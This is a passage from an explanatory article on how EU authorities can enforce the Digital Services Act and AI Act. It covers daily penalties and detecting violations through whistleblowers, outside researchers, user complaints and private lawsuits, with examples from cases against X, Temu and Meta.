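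Daily penalties could put more pressure on a company that delays than a one-off fine, because they add up until it complies. The Act caps them at 5% of a platform's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Peers reads this as 5% of annual turnover for each day of delay, which would be €1 billion a day for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the cap is instead 5% of an average day's turnover, the same company would pay up to about €2.7 million a day. Even at that lower rate, three months of delay could cost it roughly €250 million.

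### Detection without more inspectors

Authorities can also raise the chance of detection with other people's help, and several weak sources can together create a credible threat. As an invented example, suppose inspectors would detect 2% of violations, whistleblowers 5%, outside researchers 5% and private lawsuits 10%, all independently. Together they would detect about 20%. The $30,000 audit would then cost as much as the expected fine, provided every detected violation led to the full $150,000 fine.

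Whistleblowers are the most promising source of evidence of violations that leave no trace outside the company. A recruiter knows whether her employer uses ranking software, and an engineer may know that a test result in an official file is false. The AI Office's confidential channel therefore helps uncover violations that more inspectors might not find.

Whistleblowers also take large risks. In a small company, the employer may easily guess who talked, even if the authority keeps the name secret. At an AI company, an employee with shares may lose money if the company gets a large fine. Rewards could help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At 10%, an engineer would receive €10 million from a €100 million fine, which might make up for a lost career. But rewards also attract weak and malicious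 tips, which someone has to sort through.

Researchers helped build the case against X. A Paris research institute checked X's archive for advertisements that a sample of French users had seen, and found only 58% of them. Fabbri reports that the Commission's own research later supported this result. Officials might have missed the violation if they had looked only at the archive, because it doesn't show which advertisements are missing.

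This kind of detection depends on access to data, and X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications as of May 2024. Blocking researchers makes other violations harder to detect, so a calculating company has a particularly strong reason to do it. The Commission recognised this when it assessed the violation's seriousness, but fined X slightly less for it than for the checkmarks. A higher penalty for obstructing researchers would be easy to justify.

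The AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right to data. The Digital Services Act will give them some access to public data from ChatGPT, but most chatbot conversations are private. Researchers can still buy access to AI models and test them, though providers can restrict such tests in their terms of use.

Users and shoppers can also supply evidence when they can see the harm. For its Temu case, the European Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products, and it used data from customs authorities. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites complaints passed on by Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities. A person who has lost money to a scam advertisement has a much better reason to complain than an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her.

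**Private lawsuits** can lead to changes in a product without action by a regulator. Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands over its feeds. Meta gave the court no technical explanation for their design, according to Fabbri, and on appeal it dropped its objections to the initial ruling. But Peers notes that the case law has not clarified whether individuals can enforce the Digital Services Act in court.

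Lawsuits are less useful for finding hidden violations, because people have to suspect a violation before they can sue. The risk of being sued also gives companies a reason to keep bad audit results private. Legislators could partly avoid these problems by letting people claim a fixed sum for a missing notice, without proving that the software was biased. If each of 1,000 applicants could claim $500, an employer that failed to notify them could owe $500,000.

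Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people claim at least $1,000 from a company that collected their fingerprints or face scans without proper notice and consent, without having to prove further harm. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million. Fixed damages make even a fairly small chance of a lawsuit expensive, but a company can also face heavy penalties for a badly worded form.
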